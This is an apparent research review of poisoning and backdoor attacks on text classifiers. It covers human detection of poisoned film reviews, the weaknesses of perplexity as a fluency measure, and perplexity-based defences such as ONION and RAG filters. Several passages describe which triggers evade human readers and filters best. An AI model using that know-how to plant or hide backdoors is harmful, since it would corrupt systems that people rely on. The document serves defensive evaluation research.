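3. Pick out the reviews that seemed likely to be poison from 200 altered and 200 clean ones.

Five of the ten alterations came from earlier attacks. One inserts a fixed sentence, and another forces the review into a fixed sentence structure. The other three use a language model to rewrite reviews in biblical English, in the style of tweets, or as paraphrases with no requested style. For each of the five, You and Lowd made a milder version that keeps only one of its traits.

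The next table gives the human results first and then two automatic scores. "Missed" is the percentage of individual votes in which raters failed to identify the poisoned review. ParaScore uses a language model to rate how well one text paraphrases another. The last column gives the average change in GPT-2 perplexity from the original review.

| Alteration | Label consistency | Meaning | Style | Missed (%) | ParaScore | Perplexity change |
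|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.692 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 22.1 | 0.939 | −123.2 |
| Milder counterpart | 1.000 | 3.32 | 3.02 | 72.1 | 0.898 | −306.7 |
| Syntactic rewriting | 0.177 | 2.10 | 2.69 | 37.9 | 0.911 | −196.5 |
| Milder counterpart | 1.000 | 3.88 | 3.31 | 64.3 | 0.917 | −194.8 |
| Biblical style | 0.867 | 3.69 | 2.19 | 36.4 | 0.883 | −270.7 |
| Milder counterpart | 0.933 | 3.87 | 2.47 | 45.0 | 0.896 | −257.2 |
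| Tweet style | 1.000 | 3.83 | 2.81 | 54.3 | 0.884 | −244.7 |
| Milder counterpart | 1.000 | 3.84 | 2.92 | 64.3 | 0.906 | −142.8 |
| Plain paraphrase | 1.000 | 3.91 | 3.70 | 93.6 | 0.913 | −266.9 |
| Milder counterpart | 1.000 | 4.28 | 3.63 | 76.4 | 0.905 | −289.9 |

### Which labels held

Unaltered reviews had a label consistency of 0.929. You and Lowd conclude that the inserted-sentence and syntactic-rewriting attacks were not really clean-label, and that mislabelled examples raised their success rates, which were 95.7% and 80.6%.

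There is strong evidence that syntactic rewriting obscured the reviewers' opinions. It turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there", and a reader of the second version can hardly tell what the reviewer thought. Readers confirmed fewer than one label in five. If the test reviews were as garbled as the ones the students saw, the success rate of 80.6% is a poor measure of how often the classifier was wrong.

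The case is much weaker for the inserted sentence, partly because the samples were so small. The scores of 0.929 and 0.692 can't come from 20 texts, because they aren't multiples of 0.05. The paper reports leaving out texts with missing answers, and the only fractions that fit with 20 texts or fewer are 13 of 14 for the unaltered reviews and 9 of 13 for the inserted sentence. Those give 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 99% and 42% to 87%, so chance could explain the whole difference. *Kallima* also found that an inserted sentence worked 95.3% of the time with correct labels, almost the same rate as here. Even a perfect score from 15 texts is compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

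Syntactic rewriting scored 80%, 62% and 18% in three studies of film reviews. Small samples can't explain a gap that large. The studies used different raters and instructions, but the choice of texts may matter more. In the 2025 experiment, You and Lowd favoured altered reviews that an unpoisoned classifier often misclassified, and garbled reviews are probably common among those. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

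Most of the language models' rewrites scored higher than the unaltered reviews. This is less surprising given that the originals are excerpts, some too short or ambiguous to show a clear opinion, whereas language models tend to write complete sentences. The models were also told which sentiment to express, so the high scores are no evidence of label preservation. A model may have reversed a review's sentiment to match the recorded label.

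### What the raters missed

Raters missed 22% of the inserted-sentence texts and 94% of the plain paraphrases. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain because each percentage comes from 140 votes on only 20 texts, and the seven votes on each text aren't independent. For a share near 64%, the margin of error is between 8 points (if the votes were independent) and 21 points (if all seven raters always agreed).

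The plain paraphrase is also a poor backdoor, succeeding only 10.9% of the time, presumably because it has no distinctive style for the classifier to learn. The milder counterparts are more worrying for a defender, since they succeeded on 72% to nearly 100% of test texts while raters missed 45% to 76% of them.

You and Lowd report that the share missed was on average 15.6 points higher for these counterparts than for the earlier attacks. The five differences are +50, +26, +9, +10 and −17, so most of the average comes from the +50 for the inserted sentence. The gains over the biblical and tweet styles are within the margin of error.

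The students' preparation and the high share of poisoned reviews probably made the test harder for those reviews to pass than a real inspection. The inserted sentence was especially easy to spot because its wording was repeated across reviews, so a rater could recognize it from memory alone. But the students worked quickly, with an estimated 90 minutes for 400 reviews, or about 13 seconds each.

In the poisoned training set itself, about one text in 21 was altered. Suppose that someone reads 100 random texts from it and is as alert as the students were. With a missed share m, the chance of picking out at least one poisoned text is:

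1 − (1 − (1 − m)/21)^100

This gives about 98% for the inserted sentence, 82% for an alteration that raters miss 64% of the time, and 26% for the plain paraphrase. Someone who reads a fair amount of the data can therefore still pick out a poisoned review even when raters miss 64% of them. But the reader may not recognise one odd review as part of an attack, and will also pick out some clean reviews by mistake.

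### High similarity, easy to spot

The inserted sentence had the highest ParaScore of the ten alterations and was the easiest to spot. It also scored highest on a second automatic measure, the cosine similarity between the two texts, with 0.818 compared with 0.740 for the next best alteration.

Inserting a sentence leaves the original words unchanged, so most of the altered text matches the original. Readers in the detection task, like those in Tonni and colleagues' study, saw only the altered review, in which the inserted sentence abruptly changes the subject.

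ParaScore also does badly on a fairer test of a similarity score, agreement with people who compared the two versions side by side. It gave syntactic rewriting 0.911, more than most of the other rewrites, although readers rated its meaning at 2.10 out of 5, by far the lowest score. ParaScore's values for all ten alterations also fall in a narrow range, from 0.883 to 0.939, while the share that raters missed runs from 22% to 94%.

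### Perplexity fell for everything

Perplexity fell for all ten alterations, which is usually interpreted to mean that they all made the reviews more natural. The raters clearly disagreed with that interpretation for the inserted sentence and the biblical style. The size of the fall could still be informative if the alterations that lowered perplexity most were also the ones that people most often failed to notice.

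One can test this with a rank correlation. Rank the ten alterations by the fall in perplexity and again by the share missed, and let d be the difference between an alteration's two ranks. Then, for n alterations:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The value is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here Σd² is 86.5 and n is 10, so the value is 0.48, or 0.47 after correcting for two alterations with the same missed share. The table gives the result for each measure. You and Lowd do not report these figures, which are new calculations from the published results.

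| Measure | Rank correlation with the share missed |
|---|---|
| Style rating by readers | 0.85 |
| Meaning rating by readers | 0.71 |
| Fall in perplexity | 0.47 |
| ParaScore | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.14 |

Ten points are too few to show that perplexity is related to detection, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Leaving out the inserted sentence lowers the correlation to 0.28, and leaving out the biblical style raises it to 0.66. The paper also gives two values for syntactic rewriting, −196.5 in one table and −154.8 in two others. Using the second value would make the correlation 0.52.

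ParaScore's result is just as fragile, rising to 0.49 without the inserted sentence. The readers' style ratings did much better, but the same seven people had given them shortly before doing the detection task, so some of the agreement may reflect their personal tastes or what they had just learned.

The biblical style causes the largest mismatch for perplexity, with the third-largest fall but the second-lowest missed share. A language model can write fluent archaic English that may be fairly easy for GPT-2 to predict but looks out of place among film reviews. You and colleagues warned in 2023 that text which seems more natural by perplexity may be less natural in the context of its dataset. They also noted that where people write carelessly, flawless sentences can reveal that a machine wrote them.

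### Does the formatting explain the fall?

Formatting might explain the fall in perplexity, though this is conjecture and some of the evidence is against it. SST-2's irregular capitals and spacing probably make the original reviews harder for GPT-2 to predict, so a rewrite in normal formatting would have a lower perplexity even if its wording were no better.

You and Lowd converted the machine-written reviews to SST-2's format so that the classifier couldn't learn from the difference. The paper doesn't say whether GPT-2 scored them before or after the conversion. If it was after, the formatting put both versions at the same disadvantage. The texts with an inserted sentence kept the odd formatting either way, and their perplexity still fell by 123.

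Simple averaging could explain that fall. Suppose that a review has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 300, and someone adds five tokens of commonplace English with a perplexity of 30. If the other words stay as predictable as before, the new perplexity is:

exp( (20 × ln 300 + 5 × ln 30) / 25 ) ≈ 189

Perplexity falls by 111 without any change in formatting. The same addition would raise the perplexity of a text that started below 30.

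Results from other datasets fit this account. In the 2023 experiments by You and colleagues, an inserted sentence lowered average perplexity by 146 on film reviews and by 2,179 on tweets, which don't share SST-2's format, but raised it by 24 on news. A meaningless inserted token raised it by 488 on film reviews, as expected if the added words are hard to predict. Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern with word swaps, which lowered perplexity from 1,226 to 379 on tweets but raised it from 188 to 245 on news. A large fall seems to depend mainly on how unpredictable the original texts were.

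Formatting may still contribute to the fall for the machine-written reviews. Running GPT-2 on the normally formatted versions that the students read would test this and take little compute.

A few extreme texts can also distort average perplexity, as probably happened in the paper's third dataset, of blog posts. Thirteen kinds of alteration, from inserting one sentence to rewriting the whole post, all lowered the average by between 21,860 and 22,020. The originals must therefore have averaged at least 22,020, most likely because a few posts, such as strings of symbols, were nearly unpredictable. Almost any change to those posts would lower the average by about the same amount, whatever happened to the others. A median would have been much less sensitive to them.

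## Does perplexity agree with readers about fluency?

All ten alterations in the 2025 study of poisoned film reviews lowered perplexity, including those that readers spotted most easily. Language-model scores agreed more closely with readers in some other comparisons, and one of the strongest agreements comes from an early study of attacked reviews.

### A score that mostly agreed with raters

In 2020 Xu and colleagues needed an automatic measure of fluency to compare six attacks on sentiment classifiers. They first tried a version of BERT trained to predict whether a sentence is acceptable English, but it rated word salad from one attack as very acceptable. Pham and colleagues found that similar classifiers rejected most shuffled sentences, so such classifiers may detect some kinds of nonsense but not others.

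Xu and colleagues then turned to XLNet, a language model with no special training in acceptability. They scored each text by its log-probability, with a partial correction for length. For a text s of |s| tokens:

score(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

The score is negative, and closer to zero for more probable text. Dividing by |s| alone would give the negative logarithm of perplexity. The exponent of 0.8 weakens the length correction, so long texts score lower than short ones at the same perplexity. Of two texts with a perplexity of 20, one with 22 tokens would score about −19.8 and one with 82 tokens about −28.9. This length effect matters little for word swaps, which hardly change a text's length, and Xu and colleagues reported only the difference between each altered text and its original.

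On short Yelp reviews, the strongest setting of TextFooler lowered the score by 2.9, while an attack called TYC lowered it by 20.7. The team then asked people to rate the naturalness of 50 altered reviews from each of the three best attacks. It concluded that the score was a solid measure of fluency because the score agreed well with the raters across the three attacks.

That is encouraging, but they gave no correlation coefficient, and the comparison covers only three attacks. The raters also found TextFooler's strongest alterations slightly more natural than the originals, whereas the alterations scored slightly lower. A more serious problem is the attack DeepFool, whose output the raters never saw. Xu and colleagues describe that output as incoherent, and in one test it shared almost no wording with the original reviews, yet it scored 0.5 higher than those reviews.

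The raters also found that all three attacks lost some of the original sentiment, which a fluency score can't detect.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Ordinary perplexity has faults even on text that has not been attacked. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. The scores should have been similar if perplexity measured quality, but most texts under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored much lower.

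Some of the short texts were probably section headings, which this dataset stores as separate lines. But the effect also appears in ordinary sentences. One sentence, about the emperor Nero pleasing the lower class, has 17 tokens and a perplexity of 77.3. The next, about his obsession with popularity, has 10 tokens and a perplexity of 187.9. The two sentences combined have a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone.

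Averaging over tokens can't produce that result by itself. If the second sentence had stayed as hard to predict as before, the pair's perplexity would have been about 107. The second sentence must have become much easier to predict after the first, with a perplexity of about 40 instead of 187.9. The opening of any text is hard to predict because the model has little context, and the opening makes up most of a short text.

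Wang and colleagues also repeated the last few tokens of each text, which should make it worse.

| Tokens repeated | Times repeated | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 412.0 | – |
| last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 70.2 |
| last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6 |
| last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0 |

Repeating ten tokens once lowered perplexity for almost every text, because a phrase is easier for a language model to predict when it has just appeared. When only one token was repeated, perplexity rose for 70% of texts, as it should, but the average fell by 43% because a few texts with very high scores dominate it. The same probably happened with You and Lowd's blog posts.

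Punctuation also has a large effect. Removing only the final punctuation mark, a change that a reader of a review might not notice, raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all the marks raised it to 690. These figures come from a slightly different selection of texts, and extreme values probably inflate them.

Wang and colleagues collected no human ratings. They assumed, reasonably, that the original texts were good and that meaningless repetition made them worse. Perplexity tests of altered text are more reliable when the versions compared have the same length and punctuation, because an attack that adds a sentence, or a program that drops the final full stop, can change perplexity more than a badly chosen word does.

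### Correcting for rare words

Perplexity also penalises rare words, even when they fit perfectly. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts this effect. Pauls and Klein proposed it in 2012, and *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) applied it to machine-written sentences. With p(t) for the frequency of token t in the language model's training text, the formula is:

SLOR(s) = (1/|s|) × [ ln P(s) − Σ ln p(t) ]

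The sum covers every token in the text. A positive SLOR means the tokens are more probable in this order and context than expected from their frequencies alone, and a higher score is better.

The 2018 paper explains the idea with two equally fluent sentences, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. Suppose the sentences in such a pair have five tokens each and differ only in the last. In the invented numbers that follow, the first four tokens contribute −12 to the log-probability and −24 to the sum of log-frequencies.

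| | France | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of the word | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability of the word in this sentence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Perplexity | 27.7 | 69.6 |
| SLOR | 3.32 | 3.32 |

In both sentences, the country's name is 100 times more probable than its overall frequency, so SLOR scores them alike, but perplexity makes the sentence about Tuvalu look much worse.

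Repetition still inflates SLOR. A language model may give a repeated word a probability close to one, but the word's overall frequency stays the same, so each repetition raises the score. SLOR's correction for word frequency may also remove a useful signal in altered text. "Gargantuan character interaction" looks suspicious partly because "gargantuan" is rare in film reviews, and SLOR offsets the penalty for rare words.

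The evidence for SLOR is mixed. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that SLOR was the most successful score in early experiments, where the best model was a recurrent network whose scores correlated at 0.53 with human acceptability ratings. For later models, it reports that correcting for length alone, the kind of correction Xu and colleagues used, worked better. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR performed badly with the models tested, and added other corrections for frequency.

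*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) tested whether such scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. SLOR and the plain average log-probability did better than the other scores, but neither did well. When a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence were picked at random, the grammatical one scored better at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two sentences were minimally different versions of each other, the grammatical one scored better about 80% of the time. A change in score from the original sentence is therefore somewhat better evidence than a score on its own.

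In pairs of that kind, word frequency may not need much correction. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) built pairs with common and rare words. Models without instruction tuning chose the grammatical sentence 76.8% of the time on average, and their accuracy differed by only 1.5 points between common and rare words. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made a sentence's probability a less reliable sign of whether it is grammatical. That is a reason to compute perplexity with a base model instead of a chatbot.

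Asking a model directly about a sentence can predict people's ratings better than measuring the sentence's probability. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of general statements about kinds of things, the probability-based score SLOR correlated with people's acceptability ratings at 0.29 to 0.43 across six models, while the models' own answers correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. The sentences were unaltered and of one narrow type, so the gap might be different for attacked reviews.

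### Agreement on averages and on single texts

Perplexity can agree almost perfectly with readers in a study and still be a poor guide to any single text. Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) found both in the same data in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*. Eight systems rewrote informal sentences as formal ones and vice versa. Two people rated each rewrite from 0 to 100 on whether a native speaker could have written it in the target style. The team computed each rewrite's perplexity with a version of GPT-2 trained further on text in that style.

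| | Informal to formal | Formal to informal |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across the averages of eight systems | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Rank agreement across 320 single texts | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Correlation across the texts of one system | 0.30 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.42 |

The first two rows use different statistics. Rank agreement is the share of rewrite pairs on which perplexity and the raters agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A value of 0.52 therefore means that they agreed on 76% of pairs, and 0.35 means about 68%. The third row uses the same statistic as the first and shows that the drop is not just a result of comparing different statistics.

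Averaging explains much of it. A single text's perplexity depends on names, length and chance choices of wording that a reader may not care about, and these cancel out over many texts. Suppose that perplexity and the raters agree only because some systems are better than others, and that everything else about a text affects the two independently and equally strongly. If their correlation across single texts is r, the correlation between averages of n texts is:

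R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and 40 texts per system, as in this study, R is 0.94. So a weak measure can rank systems very well and still be wrong about a large share of individual texts.

The high correlations also depend on which systems the study compared. For rewrites into formal English, five systems had average perplexities between 26 and 57, and the other three between 152 and 218. If raters found those three clearly worse, the correlation would be high even if perplexity couldn't rank the other five. For rewrites into informal English, one system averaged 6,962 and the others between 24 and 205, so the 0.65 correlation may reflect little more than how people rated that one system.

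Disagreement between the raters only partly explains the weak results on single texts. The two raters' fluency scores correlated at 0.66, so a perfect measure could still reach a correlation of about 0.89 across all the texts. Informal writing is also harder to judge. The raters agreed less about it, and a fluent informal sentence can break rules that a formal one has to follow.

Average perplexity can therefore help an evaluator judge which of two attacks produces more fluent text. It is much weaker evidence of whether a particular poisoned review reads naturally, which matters because readers see reviews one at a time.

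### When averages disagree as well

Averaging removes random errors, but not an error that affects all of a system's texts in the same way. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested methods for making language models write about a chosen subject, such as carrots. They averaged perplexity and fluency over thousands of texts for each of 48 combinations of model and method, and found a rank correlation of zero between the two averages.

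A language model rated fluency, but human raters gave the same rating on about 85% of a sample of nearly 1,200 texts. That model came from the same family as the one that computed perplexity, which should have helped its ratings agree with perplexity.

The texts show why perplexity and readers disagreed. Some methods that steer a model's internal activity made it repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", and such repetitive text has very low perplexity. Other methods produced fluent but ornate prose with high perplexity. Both low and high scores therefore came from a mix of good and terrible text.

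The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number, correlated with fluency at 0.81. The correlation was high because repetition was the main fault in these texts. The ratio would be useless for Chan and colleagues' shuffled restaurant reviews, since shuffling leaves it unchanged.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, combine the two kinds of measure. They compared two explanations of a credit decision, one a repetitive list and the other a connected account. The list had a perplexity of 4.65 and the account 15.10. Their corrected score uses D, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are distinct:

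fluency–diversity rate = D² / ln(perplexity)

The list has a D of 0.62 and scores 0.25, while the account has a D of 0.92 and scores 0.31. They are now in the intended order, but the logarithm makes the score fall slowly as text becomes harder to predict. If the account's perplexity rose tenfold with the same variety of words, its score would fall only to 0.17.

### Rewrites more predictable than human writing

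Perplexity well below that of real text can be a sign that something is wrong. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) trained three models to rewrite machine-written passages to resemble human ones. Under GPT-2, the human passages had a perplexity of 23.69. Rewrites by BART-large, a fairly small model, scored 27.15, while those by the much larger Mistral-7B scored 9.03.

Lower perplexity does not always mean more natural text. Mistral's rewrites had lower perplexity than the human passages, but Paneru concludes that they were too smooth and predictable. Other measurements support this. The rewrites averaged 78 words, compared with 51 for the human passages, and used commas and contractions far more often. Their lexical diversity was 0.51, compared with 0.78 in the human passages.

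The extra length and repetition may explain much of the low perplexity, given what Wang and colleagues found. Length by itself also lowers most measures of lexical diversity, because common words recur in longer passages. Paneru had no human raters, so the study couldn't test whether readers would have preferred BART's version. But Mistral's text differed from human text in ways that would have counted as an improvement if lower perplexity were taken to mean better text.

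### Word lists that score like real text

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) tried to get good perplexity scores with text that nobody could mistake for real writing. They targeted the usual evaluation of diffusion language models, which refine many words of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. In this evaluation, researchers use GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of a model's output.

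One of the paper's four "naive" generators lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency, then repeats the list. The result begins with punctuation and words like "the", "to" and "of", and never forms a sentence. Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web pages and 20.7 for Plaid, one of the best diffusion models. With shorter lists, perplexity fell to between 4.73 and 7.14.

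A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Each text has 1,024 tokens and the list is about 400 tokens long, so the text runs through it about two and a half times. Suppose the first pass has a very high perplexity of 2,000, and GPT-2 then predicts every repeated token with certainty. The whole text has a perplexity of 2,000^(400/1,024), or about 19.5, because the predictable repetition offsets the improbable first pass.

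Researchers often also check how varied the tokens within each text are. The list passes this check too, and scores higher than real text, because it contains 400 different tokens in nearly equal numbers.

Franca and Tong also explain why improving perplexity doesn't necessarily bring a generator closer to real text. The average log-perplexity of a generator's output, multiplied by the length of the texts, is the sum of two quantities:

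variety of the generator's texts + their divergence from the scoring model

The first term is the entropy of the generator, which is zero if it always produces the same text. Perplexity can fall because the output is closer to the scoring model's distribution, or because the generator has become less varied. A generator that always produces the scoring model's most probable text gets the lowest possible perplexity, lower than a perfect copy of the scoring model would get.

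### What nine raters preferred

The word lists show that perplexity can fail, but not how often it fails on text not designed to exploit it. Franca and Tong asked nine people to compare 35-word openings from twelve trained generators and real web pages. They converted 300 of these comparisons into ratings with the Elo system used in chess.

The paper does not discuss how perplexity compares with Nemotron, the language-model judge it recommends, but the published ratings allow the comparison. Across the twelve generators, the rank correlation with high human ratings is 0.66 for low perplexity and 0.67 for Nemotron. On this evidence, the two are about equally good at predicting which trained generator people will prefer.

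Most of the disagreement between perplexity and human rankings comes from one generator, CoBit-M. It had the lowest perplexity of the twelve, at 19.3, but people ranked it ninth. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.89. CoBit-M's texts were also unusually similar to each other, which fits the theory, but raters who saw only short openings could hardly have marked it down for this similarity.

The ratings are rough because each generator had only 41 to 49 comparisons. Raters placed two generators above real web pages, which may be due to chance. Raters judged only the first 35 words, whereas GPT-2 scored texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the ratings and the GPT-2 scores don't measure quite the same thing.

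The raters did not see the naive generators' word lists because they were obviously incoherent. When these lists are included, the judge, Nemotron, has a clear advantage over perplexity, since it rated all four naive generators below every trained one. Its ratings correlated with perplexity at 0.90 among the trained generators, but at only 0.46 with the naive ones included.

Perplexity therefore seems a reasonable guide to fluency among ordinary generators that make ordinary mistakes. It is a less safe guide for adversarial text. A program that uses a language model to choose its words is already selecting for low perplexity, so the score partly measures how well that selection worked.

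### Proposed replacements

Franca and Tong recommend reporting several measures together. For the quality of single texts, they prefer ratings by a capable language-model judge, along with checks for variety within each text and between texts. They also recommend measures that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones.

One of these is new and relies on compression. It fits one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then measures how many extra bits each needs to store the other's text. The word list required an average of 3.97 extra bits per byte, and no trained generator on the same data required more than 0.46. Measuring in both directions can also reveal a generator that writes realistic but monotonous text, much as the reverse perplexity of Shen and colleagues does.

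Measures of this kind would suit comparing a whole set of altered texts with clean ones, such as checking whether 1,000 poisoned reviews resemble 1,000 clean reviews, but they can't show whether a single review reads naturally. The compression measure also uses at most two and a half characters of context, so a near-synonym in the wrong sense would barely affect it.

For researchers who still need perplexity to compare results with older papers, Franca and Tong suggest dividing it by a term for how much the tokens vary from text to text. This removes the reward for writing the same text every time, but it lets generators exploit the score in another way. One of their naive generators picks common words at random for the first half of each text and copies them into the second half, and it beats every trained diffusion model in the study on the corrected score.

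### Lowest perplexity or the range of real text

An altered text has to pass as ordinary writing, so the perplexity of ordinary writing is a more sensible target than the lowest possible score. One measure of the distance from that target is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities. In Paneru's study this distance is 0.14 for BART-large and 0.96 for Mistral, so BART-large is closer to ordinary writing even though Mistral has the lower perplexity. Comparing the full spread of scores in altered and real texts of similar length would be better still, because an average can hide a lot of variation.

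Meeting this target is not enough, though. The 400-word list scored 19.6, which is closer to real text's 17.1 than Plaid's score of 20.7 is. Real text also varies so much that its range excludes very little. A short review with a perplexity of 300 might be garbled, but it might also be normal, as many of the short Wikipedia texts were. A score inside the range is therefore weak evidence that the text is natural, though a score far outside it is a reason to look more closely.

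The range depends on the scoring model as well. Lai and colleagues scored their texts with both versions of GPT-2, and the results for text in informal style were as follows:

| Text | Informal scorer | Formal scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 115 | 270 |
| Rewritten by the BART system | 24 | 28 |
| Rewritten by the ZHOU system | 103 | 111 |

The human sentences had more than twice the perplexity of ZHOU's with the formal scorer, but the two were close with the informal scorer. Training the scorer on text from the same setting therefore removes some of the penalty for writing as people do there. Even so, six of the eight systems had lower perplexity than people did with both scorers.

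A scorer's training text also affects corrections for rare words. Feng and colleagues took the word frequencies for SLOR from the Yelp reviews they had trained their scorer on. A word that is common in newspapers but rare in reviews therefore counts as rare, which suits text that has to pass as a review.

It is less clear whether training a scorer on the right domain improves its agreement with readers. Lai and colleagues reported correlations only for the scorer that matched the target style, so their study can't show how much the match helped. The Yelp-trained scorer of Mir and colleagues showed no significant agreement with readers. Domain training can even worsen agreement if the generator learned from the same texts, as may have happened with the waitress reviews.

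## Perplexity as a filter for poisoned text

Average perplexity can help an evaluator compare two attacks, but keeping poisoned text away from a classifier requires a separate decision about each text. This is harder because perplexity matches readers' judgments much less closely on single texts than on averages. However, a filter doesn't have to measure fluency well, as long as altered texts score differently from clean ones.

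### Deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a filter that later studies often use for comparison. It checks each text just before it reaches the classifier. Most triggers at the time were words or sentences inserted where they didn't belong, so the filter looks for words that make the rest of the text harder to predict.

GPT-2 first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text. The program then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The score of word i is the fall in perplexity:

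fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. Suppose the text "The acting is zib superb", where "zib" is a meaningless trigger, has a perplexity of 400 (an invented number).

| Deleted word | Perplexity of the rest | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The | 430 | −30 |
| acting | 460 | −60 |
| is | 410 | −10 |
| zib | 70 | 330 |
| superb | 380 | 20 |

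With a threshold of 100, ONION removes only "zib", and the classifier receives "The acting is superb". With a threshold of 10, it also removes "superb", the word that makes the sentence positive. Qi and colleagues therefore used ordinary text to find the lowest threshold that didn't hurt the classifier's accuracy.

### The original results

The team tested ONION against five attacks on film reviews, tweets and news. It lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on clean text by about one point. The published results work out to an average fall in attack success of 62 points for the four attacks that insert words and 38 points for the one that inserts a sentence. The sentence attack still succeeded on 37% to 77% of texts.

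The most detailed results are for a single rare word inserted into film reviews. ONION removed this trigger from 76% of the poisoned reviews, and the attack then succeeded on only 18% of those. Some of these successes were probably ordinary mistakes, since the classifier also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews. The attack succeeded on every review where the trigger remained.

ONION also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. Most of these words were rare ones. Qi and colleagues argue that such deletions do little harm. But their breakdown implies that the classifier was right about 90% of the reviews that lost no words and 82% of those that lost some. Reviews with rare words may have been harder to classify in the first place, so the deletions needn't be the cause. (The breakdown also implies an overall accuracy of 87.8%, while the paper gives 89.95%, so at least one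 of its figures must be wrong.)

An inserted sentence is harder to remove than a rare word because deleting one word from a fluent sentence leaves a gap, which can raise perplexity instead of lowering it. *RAP* (2021), which proposes a rival defence, found that ONION worked well against rare words but was not practical against a natural sentence. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* also describes perplexity as insufficient against triggers that are sentences or sentence structures.

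The gap was even larger when Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean a training set of film reviews. With a BERT classifier, ONION lowered the rare-word attack's success rate by 87 points but the sentence attack's by 3. It deleted only some words of the inserted sentence, and the classifier learned the rest as a trigger.

### False positives and AUC

Someone checking a training set may prefer to flag whole texts instead of deleting words. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) adapts ONION to do this by scoring each text on how much deleting a token changes its perplexity. Simpler filters use the perplexity of the whole text. Both kinds of filter flag texts that score above a threshold.

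In the detailed test, a review counts as flagged if ONION deletes any word from it. By that measure, ONION flagged 78% of the poisoned film reviews and wrongly flagged 29% of the clean ones (the false-positive rate). If 100 reviews in a set of 10,000 were poisoned, the filter would flag about 78 poisoned reviews and 2,850 clean ones at those rates, so fewer than 3% of the flagged reviews would be poisoned.

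A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but also misses more poisoned texts. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one:

AUC = P(score of altered text > score of clean text)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means performance no better than chance. Below 0.5, altered texts usually score lower than clean ones. For example, if three altered texts have perplexities of 30, 120 and 200, and three clean texts have 15, 40 and 90, the altered text scores higher in seven of the nine altered-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A threshold of 100 catches two altered texts without a false positive. To catch the third, the threshold has to drop below 30, which also flags two of the three clean texts.

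A defender can also rank a training set by perplexity and read the highest-scoring texts first. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), the defender would need to read about 20,000 SST-2 texts in this order to find 80% of the poisoned ones. The standard training set has about 67,000 texts, so finding the same share in random order would mean reading about 54,000. The ranking helps, but 20,000 texts are still more than most people would read.

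### Setting a threshold on clean text

Defenders usually don't know what the poisoned texts look like, so they set the threshold using only clean text. They measure the perplexity of a sample of clean texts and choose a percentile as the threshold. At the 95th percentile, the filter will flag about 5% of clean texts that resemble the sample.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, used a perplexity filter to protect collections of documents that a language model searches before it answers a question. The filter splits each text into two parts and flags it if either part has unusually high perplexity, or if the perplexities of the two parts differ by an unusual amount. A garbled passage affects the perplexity of a short part more than that of the whole text. They set the thresholds using percentiles from 1,000 randomly sampled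 texts.

When the collection contained no planted texts, this filter and a check for texts suspiciously similar to the question together wrongly flagged 2% to 6% of clean texts. A filter based on whole-text perplexity wrongly flagged 14% to 22% of them, and it missed 24% to 59% of the planted texts when there was an attack.

A percentile cutoff chosen for one kind of text may not suit another. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used GPT-2 to score clean text from three datasets, and the median perplexity was 25 for exam questions, 92 for harmless requests that sound risky, and 233 for tweets. A threshold of 100 might be reasonable for the exam questions, but it would flag more than half of the tweets.

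ONION's word scores have the same problem because they are differences in perplexity, not ratios. If removing a word lowers perplexity by 20%, the score is about 10 points for a text with a perplexity of 52, the average for AG News in one earlier study, and 132 points for a text at 660, the average for that study's tweets. A threshold of 50 would keep the word in the first text and delete it in the second.

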